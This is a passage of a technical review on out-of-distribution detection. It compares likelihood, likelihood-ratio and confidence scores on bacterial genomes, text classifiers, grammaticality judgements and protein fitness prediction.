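A real classifier takes in some of the background, although the formula assumes that it ignores all of it. With a larger RoBERTa model (355 million parameters), confidence caught up with perplexity at separating IMDB from Yelp. The researchers suspect that this model had learned some background features. Performance on the news topics hardly changed.

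### Small edits and repetition

Both scores did much worse on texts that people or programs had written to expose a classifier's weaknesses. One such set adds the words "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of a Multi-NLI pair. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.516 for these pairs, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196 because repetition raises the likelihood per token.

Perplexity did even worse, at 0.045, on pairs in which the second sentence repeats the first with one word replaced by its opposite. The researchers class this as a semantic shift, but confidence scored only 0.553. A classifier trained on Multi-NLI can learn that sentences with many words in common usually follow from each other, and then apply that rule confidently where it doesn't hold. Perplexity did detect one set with many shared words almost perfectly, at 0.983, because a program had generated its sentences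 from a few fixed templates.

Another set contained IMDB reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. Perplexity scored 0.535 and confidence 0.637. These low detection scores aren't clearly a failure, because a reversed review still belongs to one of the two known classes, and a classifier that labels it correctly should be confident.

### Bacteria discovered after 2016

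New classes can arise naturally, for example when biologists discover a new group of bacteria. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a test from such discoveries in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes and used the genus, the level above species, as the class. They trained on ten genera known before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. They used sixty genera first discovered between 2011 and 2016 to tune the methods, and another sixty discovered after 2016 for the final test. The familiar test strings came from the same ten genera as the training data, but from genomes sequenced after 2016, so they didn't overlap with the training genomes.

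All strings were fragments of 250 bases, a common length for sequencing machines. The generative model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one base at a time, and it predicted the next base correctly 45% of the time. The classifier was a convolutional network that was 82% accurate on the ten genera.

The likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. Ren and colleagues traced this to GC-content, the share of bases that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. Their model gave higher likelihoods to fragments with more G and C. For example, if a simple model gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each, and A and T 0.2 each, a 250-base fragment with 70% GC has a log-likelihood about 20 nats higher than one with 50%, whatever genes they contain. A fragment from an unknown genus can therefore get a high likelihood just because its GC-content is high.

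On new genera, classifier confidence had an AUROC of 0.634, practically the same as the likelihood's. The text results suggested that confidence would do clearly better, because new genera are a semantic shift. But the genera in this test are mixed together in one family tree, and a 250-base fragment contains little evidence of its genus, so the classifier was probably unsure about many familiar fragments too.

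### How the ratio cancels the background

Ren and colleagues therefore trained a second generative model, the background model, and subtracted its log-likelihood from that of the first. Write p for the main model and p₀ for the background model. If background and class features are independent,

ln p(x) − ln p₀(x) = [ln p − ln p₀] + [ln p(class features) − ln p₀(class features)]

If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero, leaving only the second. The second bracket is large when the string contains patterns that the main model has learned and the background model hasn't. A low ratio counts as a sign of an unfamiliar class.

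The background model has the same architecture as the main one. It is trained on copies of the familiar fragments in which some of the bases, usually 10% to 20%, have been randomly replaced with other bases. This breaks up most long patterns but barely changes the composition. With 10% of bases replaced, a pattern of 12 bases survives intact 28% of the time, while a GC-content of 60% falls to about 59%. A penalty on large weights also keeps the background model from learning detailed patterns.

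Ren and colleagues ran the same comparison on images, with clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

| Score | New bacteria | Digits, after clothing | House numbers, after photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.626 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Confidence | 0.634 | 0.734 | 0.910 |
| Confidence of 20 averaged classifiers | 0.695 | 0.857 | 0.946 |
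| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 | 0.942 | 0.728 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.755 | 0.994 | 0.930 |

The likelihood ratio was the best score in two of the three tests and close to the best in the third. On clothing images, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood, and the ratio removed most of that effect. Its AUROC on bacteria was still a modest 0.755, and at a true-positive rate of 80%, its false-positive rate was 47%, compared with 66% for the plain likelihood.

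### When the ratio fails

The ratio depends on how much the background model learns. When Ren and colleagues replaced only 1% of the bases and used no weight penalty, the two models were nearly the same and the AUROC on the tuning genera was 0.551, compared with 0.775 at the best setting. With 20% of the bases replaced and the strongest penalty, the background model learned too little and the AUROC fell to 0.706. In the extreme case, a background model that gave every base a probability of 1/4 would subtract the same number from every fragment, so the ratio would rank the fragments exactly as the likelihood does.

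Random replacement also works only if it disrupts the class features more than the background, and in the bit-string example it doesn't. An ideal background model would match the distribution of the background bits exactly and assign each class bit a probability of 0.5 of being one. The ratio's AUROC for detecting the third class would then rise from 0.53 to 0.86. But flipping 10% of the training bits lowers the share of ones from 0.90 to 0.82 in the background and from 0.60 to 0.58 in class A's bits. A background model trained on these strings therefore models the background inaccurately while still capturing most of the class information. As a result, the background shifts the ratio by about 6 nats from string to string, the class bits contribute less than one nat, and the AUROC stays near 0.52.

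The ratio can also fail when the new class resembles a familiar one. *Lelliottia* was genetically very close to one of the ten training genera, and the ratio detected it with an AUROC of only 0.535, compared with 0.866 for the 20 averaged classifiers. The classifiers probably did better because *Lelliottia* belongs to the same family as *Escherichia* and *Salmonella*, so its fragments fit several known genera about equally well, which lowers the classifiers' confidence. The ratio did better on *Dietzia*, with an AUROC of 0.796 compared with 0.306 for the classifiers, which were more confident about this new genus than about familiar ones.

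Cancelling the background is a mistake if the change is in the background. In the bit-string example, the plain likelihood detects strings with a coin-flip background almost perfectly, while the ideal ratio has an AUROC of 0.5. Anyone who uses the ratio is therefore assuming that such changes don't matter.

The best settings can vary with the unfamiliar data too. Ren and colleagues tuned their clothing model on printed letters, where the AUROC ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 depending on the settings. Even a setting near the top of that range missed many letters, though it detected handwritten digits almost perfectly. When they tuned on randomly altered clothing pictures instead of real unfamiliar data, the AUROC on the digits was still 0.958.

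### Larger language models

A language model trained on much of the web can serve as a background model. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned model with its likelihood under the same model before fine-tuning. Both versions have learned general English, so its contribution largely cancels, and the ratio measures what fine-tuning added. They report that the ratio detects unfamiliar texts well, including questions outside a question-answering system's subject. Fine-tuning on film reviews, for example, also makes their vocabulary more probable, so this ratio can respond to a change of topic or style, unlike a ratio whose background model is trained on perturbed copies of the familiar data.

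More recent work supports parts of the pattern found in 2021. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a classifier to tell machine-written text from human writing, each time holding out one of ten subject areas for testing. Of 10,000 texts from the held-out areas, the classifier gave 99.4% a probability of at least 0.95 for one of the two labels, and those labels were often wrong. As in the earlier tests, confidence did not reveal the background shift, but here the shift also caused many labelling errors.

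*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compared the perplexity of statements under the language model OLMo with how often their word sequences occur in OLMo's published training data. The two were highly correlated, so perplexity depends strongly on how familiar the wording is, which makes this likelihood score sensitive to background shifts.

Neither study tests likelihood and confidence on the same texts, and neither covers new classes, so the claim that confidence is better for new classes still rests mainly on the older experiments. A third kind of score, the distance between texts in a language model's internal features, may make the choice between likelihood and confidence less important. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) measured this distance in a model that had not been fine-tuned and detected texts from other domains almost perfectly. In Balachandran's later experiments, distance worked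 well on text of a very different kind but was much less reliable on new classes within a familiar collection.

### One model for both scores

A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of a string within each class. It can use a separate model for each class or a single model that is given the label before the text. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a likelihood and a confidence.

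It might seem that training such a model on likelihood would make it good at both tasks. But the loss on a labelled string splits into two parts:

−ln p(x, y) = −ln p(x) − ln p(y | x)

With K equally common classes, a model that ignores the label can give each class a probability of 1/K. Learning about the labels can therefore improve its log-likelihood by at most the ln K nats mentioned earlier, however long the string is.

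For a film review of 200 tokens with a loss of 3 nats per token, the first term is 600 nats. Going from pure guessing to perfect sentiment labels lowers the loss by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is about 0.1% of the total. Predicting the wording better by 0.0035 nats per token would lower it as much, so a model with limited capacity will often gain more by improving its predictions of the wording. Confident mistakes can add far more than ln K to the loss, which also favours keeping the classes close together.

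Fetaya and colleagues tested whether variety in the background was the cause. They mixed pairs of pictures from different classes pixel by pixel and checked whether the model could distinguish the mixtures from real pictures. For handwritten digits, the likelihood fell between one picture and the other, and every mixture passed as real in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the mixtures had a slightly higher likelihood than the real pictures, and all of them passed in 1,179 pairs.

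They then placed the digits on photographic backgrounds. Classification accuracy barely fell, from 99% on plain backgrounds to 98%, but the pictures took 4.58 bits per pixel value to encode instead of 1.10. The model now gave mixtures of two digits a high likelihood, as it had with mixtures of photographs. Since the digits hadn't changed, the background must have caused the failure.

The same argument explains why the likelihood can't reveal a wrong label. Changing a picture's label from "cat" to "dog" lowers its joint log-probability by much less than the difference in log-probability between two correctly labelled pictures. In Fetaya and colleagues' experiments, even models that classified well didn't assign unusually low likelihoods to pictures with wrong labels.

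### Generative and discriminative text classifiers

In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared generative and discriminative classifiers on nine text datasets, with 2,835 training runs. The discriminative classifier was a transformer encoder, which reads the whole text and outputs only label probabilities. One generative classifier was an autoregressive transformer that reads a label before the text and scores the text once for each possible label. Another was a diffusion model, which learns to restore masked words. The team trained networks of 1, 6 and 12 layers from scratch, on training sets ranging from 128 labelled texts to the full datasets.

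With one layer, only the encoder kept improving as the training data grew. With 12 layers, both generative classifiers did better than the encoder when labels were scarce, but their advantage shrank as the data grew. This agrees with an older theory that generative classifiers learn faster but reach a higher final error. With full data, the best large model was an encoder trained to fill in masked words, including the label at the end of the text.

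The generative classifier's advantage with few labels mostly disappeared when training started from pre-trained models. BERT, an encoder, then beat GPT-2 on most datasets at every amount of data. Both kinds of model learn a lot about text during pre-training, so the generative classifier has less to gain from modelling the text again. The two models also differ in their training data and design, so it is hard to say how much of BERT's lead comes from the type of classifier.

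The generative classifiers differed in how well they handled damaged text. With 12 layers, the encoder's score fell by a tenth when 51.1% of the tokens were deleted, compared with 37.8% for the autoregressive classifier and 54.5% for the diffusion model. The encoder's confidence matched its accuracy well at all sample sizes on SST-5, a set of film reviews with five levels of sentiment. The researchers didn't test any of the classifiers on texts from another source.

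### Misleading cues

A misleading cue is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but has nothing to do with the class, such as a writing style that happens to be common in positive reviews. Li, Kumar and Pathak argued in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) that generative classifiers depend less on such cues. The intuition is that a discriminative classifier can rely on the easiest cue that predicts the label, while a generative one has to model the whole input.

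Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, point out that most of the evidence for this comes from images and that many comparisons don't control for the size and design of the networks. Their main experiment uses artificial data with one feature that determines the class, one misleading feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and some noise. A discriminative network with 17,410 parameters was more accurate than a generative one with 18,440, both overall and in the worst group, meaning the combination of label and misleading feature on which a classifier is least accurate. As the number of noise features grew, the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance.

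The networks in this experiment have the same number of parameters but differ in what they can represent. Within each class, the misleading feature forms a large cluster and a small one, because it disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The generative network models each feature with a single bell curve, which can't fit two clusters. Its poor results may come from that restriction as much as from the generative approach. A language model doesn't have this problem, since softmax can represent any set of probabilities for the next token.

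The text experiments avoid the restriction but are less controlled, because they again compare BERT with GPT-2. In one, a language model rewrote film reviews in Generation Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English. Each test review had a randomly chosen style. GPT-2's accuracy in the worst group was close to zero, and BERT's was about 0.27.

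Kasa, Raavi and colleagues stress that both models had an overall accuracy of about 0.90. That figure can't come from test texts split into four equal groups, because a score of zero in one group would limit overall accuracy to 0.75. But a classifier that used only style would get exactly that figure on texts with the training correlation. BERT, too, must have relied heavily on style.

The second text experiment used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. Mentions of some groups correlate with toxicity in the data. The pre-trained BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 0.448, compared with 0.328 for the generative GPT-2 and 0.406 for a GPT-2 that read the text before predicting the label. Among the large models trained from scratch, the GPT-2 that read the text first did best at 0.540, ahead of BERT at 0.422 and the generative GPT-2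 at 0.367.

With exact models, the choice between the two approaches wouldn't matter, because both would give the same p(y | x). In the slang experiment, style legitimately provides ln 9, or 2.2 nats, of evidence as long as the training correlation holds. A generative classifier can easily count this evidence more than once, as it did with the repeated "great" in the earlier example. If the model assigns each of ten slang words a log-probability 0.5 nats higher in positive reviews, the differences add up to 5 nats and can outweigh the actual opinion. Likelihood training does little to correct this, since the label contributes so little to the total likelihood. A model that reads the text first avoids the problem because it predicts the label directly instead of adding up evidence over every word.

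The results on text show that generative classifiers are not automatically safe from misleading cues. They don't show that generative classifiers are always worse, and Kasa, Raavi and colleagues don't claim that. Their test used strong cues, and the gap between the two models shrank as the correlation weakened.

### Combining likelihood and confidence

The most obvious combination is to multiply the two scores. In a generative classifier, this gives the joint probability of the string and its best label:

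ln p(x, best label) = ln p(x) + ln(confidence)

But confidence can't be lower than 1/K, so the second term lies between −ln K and zero. In the bit-string example it varies by at most 0.69 nats, while the first term varies by about 20. The product therefore ranks strings almost exactly as the likelihood alone does.

Giving each score its own threshold avoids this. If each threshold flags 2.5% of familiar strings, together they flag at most 5%. In the example, the pair would catch almost every string with a coin-flip background, but it would do less well on the third class. A confidence threshold that catches 24% of third-class strings already flags 3% of familiar ones, because many third-class strings lean towards class A or B by chance.

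The results for bacteria suggest that combining the scores could help with real data, since the likelihood ratio missed *Lelliottia* and the classifiers missed *Dietzia*. But Ren and colleagues didn't test this. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* also recommends hybrid models for cases where both shifts occur together, without testing any. Using both scores wouldn't have helped much with the paper's hardest texts, where both were close to guessing or worse. Li and colleagues go further and argue that changing the scoring rule can't fix a detector built on a classifier of familiar data.

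Some direct evidence supports a different combination, in which class labels help to build a better likelihood. For *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019), people wrote about 4,000 sentences that a task-based dialogue system shouldn't be able to handle. A plain likelihood wasn't enough to separate these from normal requests, but a likelihood ratio was. The best results came from adding up a generative classifier's class likelihoods to get p(x), then taking the ratio. Requests to such a system are short and their wording depends strongly on the task, so the label accounts for a larger share of the likelihood than it would in a long review. This favours generative classifiers, and the gain may be smaller for longer texts.

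## Does string probability separate valid strings from invalid ones?

A string can come from a familiar source and still be invalid. Grammar and protein function are good areas for studying this because speakers can judge whether a sentence is grammatical and laboratory assays can measure how well a protein works. In both fields, likelihood is more reliable for comparing closely matched strings than for judging a single string.

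The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in 1957 that if we ranked strings of a given length by their statistical resemblance to English, we would find "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list". His best-known example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Speakers accept this sentence as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order, although both strings were very improbable when he wrote them. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why we should expect this scatter and tests the idea on language models.

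### Messages and errors

Their theory divides the production of a sentence into two steps. A speaker first chooses a message m, with probability P(m), and then puts it into words. The wording usually follows the grammar (g = 1), but sometimes it contains an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is the sum over all the ways of producing it:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Hu and colleagues then simplify. They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. Errors are rare, with a probability of about ε, and each error leads to one of K possible wrong forms. If s is the grammatical wording of m, and s′ differs from it by a single error, then

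P(s) ≈ P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (ε / K) · P(m)

The message term cancels when we compare the two strings, leaving a log-likelihood difference of ln(K/ε). With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, the grammatical string is 1,000 times more probable, a difference of 6.9 nats.

If the messages differ, the difference between their log-probabilities is added to this, and it can easily exceed 6.9 nats. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" isn't, but "he" is a far more common subject than "Cordelia". A model could therefore give the second sentence a higher likelihood even if it has learned the rule for "herself".

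### Eight sentences about the moon

Hu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the eight strings formed by choosing "The" or "A", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical. On Earth, a message about the one moon is the most probable, a message about some moon is less probable, and a message about several moons is improbable.

To see what follows, suppose these three messages have probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁹, and each error multiplies the probability by 1/100. The formula then gives:

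| String | Grammatical? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | yes | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A moon emerges | yes | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The moon emerge | no | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The moons emerges | no | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The moons emerge | yes | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A moon emerge | no | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A moons emerges | no | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A moons emerge | no | 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

"The moons emerge" ranks below two ungrammatical strings because its message is so improbable. GPT-2 also assigns one of them, "The moon emerge", a higher likelihood than "The moons emerge".

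The example also shows that a difference of one word doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. "The moon emerge" is one edit away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges". With these numbers, more than 99% of its probability comes from failed attempts at "The moon emerges". Hu and colleagues count seven pairs in which a grammatical and an ungrammatical string differ by one edit, and likelihood ranks only five of them correctly here. Their formal definition of a minimal pair would exclude the other two, because it requires that the ungrammatical string very probably be an attempt at the same message as the grammatical one.

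### Minimal pairs and pooled sentences

The theory leads to three predictions. The log-likelihoods of the two sentences in a minimal pair should be correlated, because the sentences share a message. The difference between them should be larger where people find the ungrammatical sentence much worse. And when all the sentences are pooled, likelihood may do poorly at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because their messages differ.

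Hu and colleagues tested these predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. One English set, BLiMP, contains pairs that a program generated from templates. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), it has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 kinds of contrast, across 12 areas of grammar. Another set has separate plausible and implausible halves, so the tests didn't depend on the messages being plausible. The English models were GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3 (70 billion). The Chinese models were another GPT-2 and a smaller Llama 3 (8 billion). All four were base models, without instruction tuning.

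The first prediction held in both languages, and the correlation generally weakened as the paired sentences differed more in meaning. This supports the theory only weakly, because paired sentences share most of their words and would have similar likelihoods under almost any theory of language.

The second test is more demanding because the human ratings don't depend on the models. Native speakers had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. In both languages, the difference in ratings within a pair correlated with the difference in log-likelihood. The theory also predicts a weaker correlation for less closely matched pairs. The English data showed this, but the Chinese data did not clearly show it, perhaps because those pairs varied less in how closely they matched.

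The researchers tested the third prediction only in English. Within each pair, the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher likelihood about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled the sentences, none of the five scores they used had an AUROC above 0.75.

This effect can be large. Suppose an error always lowers a sentence's log-probability by 6.9 nats, and the log-probabilities of messages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 nats. Likelihood then ranks every perfectly matched pair correctly, but its AUROC on the pooled sentences is only 0.69.

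The models also ranked about one pair in five incorrectly. Some of these pairs may differ too much in meaning, and for others the models may not have learned the rule. We can't tell from the overall accuracy how many of the errors have each cause.

Language models almost always write grammatical sentences, but the probabilities they assign separate these poorly from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues find this counterintuitive. It can happen because ungrammatical sentences can have a small total probability even if some of them are individually more probable than many grammatical ones, as in the earlier example of a million valid strings and 10,000 invalid ones.

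### Five ways to score a sentence

The first of the five scores is the plain log-likelihood, ln p(s). No threshold on it can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones perfectly if sentences can be any length. Suppose a model gives some ungrammatical string a probability of one in a billion. Since probabilities add up to at most one, no more than a billion strings can be at least that probable. There are infinitely many grammatical strings, so nearly all of them must have a lower likelihood than the ungrammatical one.

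The other four scores try to remove the effects of length and word frequency. For a sentence of N tokens:

- The uniform comparison subtracts the log-likelihood that the sentence would have if every token in the vocabulary were equally probable. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so this adds 10.8 nats per token.
- The frequency comparison subtracts the sum of ln p(w) over the tokens, where p(w) is how common the token w is in general text. A rare word then costs less.
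- The mean log-likelihood is ln p(s) / N.
- The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) is the frequency comparison divided by N. It measures how much more probable the context makes each token, on average, than the token's general frequency does.

The uniform and frequency comparisons are likelihood ratios, like the one Ren and colleagues used on bacterial genomes. The next table applies all five scores to four invented sentences. The frequency comparison assumes that the tokens' log-frequencies sum to −150 nats in each long sentence and −56 in each short one.

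| Sentence | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Uniform comparison | Frequency comparison | Mean | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, grammatical | 20 | −70 | 146.5 | 80 | −3.5 | 4.0 |
| Long, ungrammatical | 20 | −90 | 126.5 | 60 | −4.5 | 3.0 |
| Short, grammatical | 8 | −28 | 58.6 | 28 | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| Short, ungrammatical | 8 | −40 | 46.6 | 16 | −5.0 | 2.0 |

The plain log-likelihood favours short sentences, so it ranks the short ungrammatical sentence above the long grammatical one. The uniform and frequency comparisons overcorrect for length and rank the long ungrammatical sentence above the short grammatical one. Only the mean and SLOR rank both grammatical sentences above both ungrammatical ones.

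The mean and SLOR also did best in the experiments, though the scores of valid and invalid strings still overlapped a lot. Both can correct for length, and SLOR can also correct for rare words, but neither can remove the effect of an improbable message. If "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" both have three tokens, dividing by three can't change which scores higher. SLOR would allow for "moons" being rarer than "moon", but the idea of several moons emerging might still be less probable than its separate words suggest.

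### Does a model that knows grammar need pairs?

Researchers disagree about what the result for pooled sentences means. The dispute began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three models to judge sentences. The models' answers were often wrong and varied from one trial to the next, whereas people's judgements are stable and accurate. Another team, including Hu, then examined likelihoods within pairs and reached much more favourable conclusions about the models.

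Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that Hu and colleagues had held people and models to different standards. People had judged single sentences, while the models only had to favour one sentence in a pair. Leivada and colleagues argue that if likelihood reflects grammatical knowledge, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They add that a model that needs such comparisons already differs from people, who can judge a sentence on its own.

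The 2025 paper replies that we should expect no threshold even from a model with excellent grammar, because messages vary so much in probability. Hu and colleagues also object to asking models directly whether a sentence is grammatical, since a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" might know the rules of a language and still be unable to answer. They argue that a fair test must suit whatever it measures, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes a similar case against applying human standards to language models without first justifying them. The critics haven't been persuaded, and Günther, Bornemann and colleagues, in *Of Apples and Oranges*, still call for more rigour in comparisons between people and models.

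Each side seems right about a different claim. Leivada and colleagues are right that a single sentence's likelihood doesn't reliably show whether it is grammatical, and none of the five scores solves this. But their conclusion about the model's knowledge doesn't follow, because likelihood would fail in the same way even if the model had learned every rule.

Hu and colleagues' reply rebuts an argument that the models lack grammatical knowledge, but it doesn't prove that they have it. A model might often give the grammatical sentence a higher probability just because the short word sequences in it are more common. The correlation with human ratings makes purely accidental success less likely, though people may also give lower ratings to sentences with uncommon word sequences.

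People's ratings don't depend on grammar alone either. In Hu and colleagues' theory, a sentence's acceptability depends on both the plausibility of its message and the number of errors. People can apparently set plausibility aside when asked about grammar, but a language model's likelihood always includes it, even if the model's internal features represent grammar separately. A classifier trained on those features might judge single sentences better than likelihood does, just as Balachandran's classifier, trained on labeled data, found the Macintosh posts that the distance measures had missed.

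### From evolutionary frequency to protein function

Biologists use likelihood similarly, to estimate how well a protein works. *RITA* (2022) treats the likelihood that a model assigns to a whole protein as the protein's fitness. Another common method, used in *ProtLingo* (2026), compares the log-likelihoods of the new and original amino acids only at the mutated position. The original protein and its mutant resemble a minimal pair, except that the assay measures how well each one works instead of classifying it as valid or invalid.

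The measurements mostly come from deep mutational scans, in which a laboratory makes many variants of one protein and tests them all. A common subject is β-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria survive penicillin. Researchers calculate the Spearman correlation between the likelihoods and the measurements, which is 1 if the two rankings of the variants are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

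The case for using likelihood rests on an idea about evolution. Suppose a lineage evolves for so long that its starting point no longer matters. Under standard models of population genetics, the probability of finding sequence x is then

p∞(x) = exp(β · f(x)) / Z

where f(x) is the logarithm of its fitness, β is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An exact model of p∞ would rank all sequences by fitness.

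But real proteins share ancestors, and many haven't had time to diverge much. *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (Weinstein, Amin and colleagues, 2022) shows that the distribution of observed sequences, p₀, can therefore differ from p∞ no matter how many sequences biologists collect.

Suppose an ancestral protein had the amino acids AA at two positions. One descendant changed the first position, giving GA, and one of its own descendants later changed the second, giving GC. Neither change affects how well the protein works, and biologists now find AA, GA and GC equally often. AC would work just as well, but no lineage happened to produce it. An exact model of the observed sequences therefore gives AC a probability of zero, the same as it gives a broken protein.

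A cruder model that treats the two positions as independent does better. One third of the training strings have A in the first position and one third have C in the second, so the model gives AC a probability of 1/9. If all four versions work equally well, p∞ gives each a probability of 1/4, and the crude model's divergence from p∞ is 0.11 nats, compared with 0.29 for the exact model.

Weinstein and colleagues prove that it's impossible to tell from observed sequences alone how much of their distribution is due to fitness and how much to ancestry. If the order in which biologists list the sequences carries no information, some alternative fitness function always explains the data just as well without any shared ancestry. For example, two proteins may resemble each other because they share a recent ancestor or because both are close to the best possible design.

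A second theorem gives conditions under which a simplified model is closer to p∞ than the observed distribution is. Roughly, the model has to be able to describe p∞ better than it can describe the data. The theorem also requires a mathematical property that many simple models have but neural networks aren't guaranteed to have.

### Better models of the data, worse estimates of function

To find out whether this happens with real proteins, Weinstein and colleagues had to estimate how well an exact model of p₀ would predict function. They used a very flexible statistical model that approaches p₀ as the data grow and gives a range of plausible values for p₀. They compared it with three existing kinds of model: one that treats every position as independent, a variational autoencoder (EVE) and an autoregressive model (WaveNet).

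The first test used 37 laboratory assays, and the second used mutations in 97 human genes that doctors had classified as harmful or harmless. The table counts the cases in which the evidence clearly favoured one side.

| Model | Assays: model better | Assays: exact p₀ better | Genes: model better | Genes: exact p₀ better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent positions | 35 of 37 | 0 | 31 of 97 | 5 |
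| EVE | 35 of 37 | 1 | 46 of 97 | 4 |
| WaveNet | 36 of 37 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

The results for genes are less decisive, partly because most genes had only a handful of classified mutations. On the assays, the flexible model fitted new sequences from the same protein families better than WaveNet did in 27 cases and about equally well in the other ten, but it predicted function less accurately. As the researchers gradually made another model more flexible, it generally fitted the sequences better and predicted function worse. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with image features, where distributions that fitted familiar pictures worse detected unfamiliar ones better.

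The comparison requires enough sequences, because a flexible model can also do badly for lack of data. In a simulation where an exact model of p₀ was best, the test too often favoured the simpler model when data were scarce. The researchers therefore checked that the flexible model's predictions levelled off as they added real sequences. In their β-lactamase example, the predictions levelled off well below those of the existing models.

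### Which species biologists sequence

How often a sequence appears in a database depends on ancestry, but also on the species it comes from, because biologists sequence some species far more than others. According to *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, public databases over-represent common laboratory organisms, pathogens, proteins related to humans and protein families that are easy to test. *Approaching Optimal pH Enzyme Prediction with Large Language Models* notes that the UniProt database has twice as many sequences from bacteria as from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

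If a database contains one species' version of an enzyme eight times as often as another's, an exact model of the database gives the first version a log-likelihood 2.1 nats higher, even if both work equally well. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* cites evidence that trained models also give systematically higher likelihoods to proteins from some species than to the corresponding proteins from others, because of imbalances in the training data. Someone who uses likelihood to improve an enzyme from an underrepresented species might therefore only make it more like the version from a well-represented one.

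The probability of a sentence or a protein depends partly on factors other than its validity. A sentence can be probable because people often have a reason to say it, and a protein can be probable because many organisms inherited it or biologists often sequenced it. These factors are not directly related to grammar or function, and they vary enough to hide a moderate difference in validity.

Matched pairs remove less of this effect for proteins than for sentences. Comparing a mutant with its original cancels much of the advantage of a popular species, since the two sequences are almost the same. But it can't fix the problem with AC in the earlier example, because ancestry determined which combinations of amino acids ever appeared. *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity* cites work in which accounting for evolutionary relationships improved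 predictions of mutation effects. Weinstein and colleagues' first theorem implies that any such correction must rely on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the sequences.

### Larger models, more sequences and assay labels

The evidence on whether larger protein models predict function better is mixed. In *RITA*, larger models predicted mutation effects better. But Weinstein and colleagues cite later work on the ProGen2 family, in which fitness predictions got worse beyond a certain model size while the fit to the sequences kept improving. The two results may be compatible. *VenusMutHub* (2025) lists RITA's largest model at 1.2 billion parameters and ProGen2's at 6.4 billion, so the RITA models may have been too small to show the decline. The two families also had different training data.

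More recent work suggests that the choice of training data can matter as much as model size. *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model* (2025) found that AMPLIFY models performed about as well as ESM2 models almost twice their size. The tests covered the brightness of a fluorescent protein, the binding of a small protein called GB1, and stability, measured by resistance to protein-cutting enzymes. However, the researchers had trained the models further on assay results, so the comparison is weak evidence about their likelihoods.

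Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested how the amount of training data affects one model, AMPLIFY, by training it separately on 14 yearly versions of the same sequence database, from 2011 to 2024. The correlation between likelihood and function, averaged over 213 sets of measurements, peaked at 0.38. It didn't rise steadily, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 although the database gained a billion sequences. Each year's model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of these changes.

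For β-lactamase, an unusually well-studied protein, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years, so more sequences can help a lot for some proteins. The average doesn't show this because the correlation rose less, or even fell, for proteins with fewer known relatives.

Assay results helped much more consistently. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to AMPLIFY's internal features using 10% of the measurements from an assay, the correlation on the rest rose to 0.52. With 80%, it was about 0.675. These figures are somewhat inflated because the training and test variants often had mutations at the same positions. A model given only the amino acid at each position also did well on this test, but its performance dropped to near zero when the training and test mutations were at different positions.

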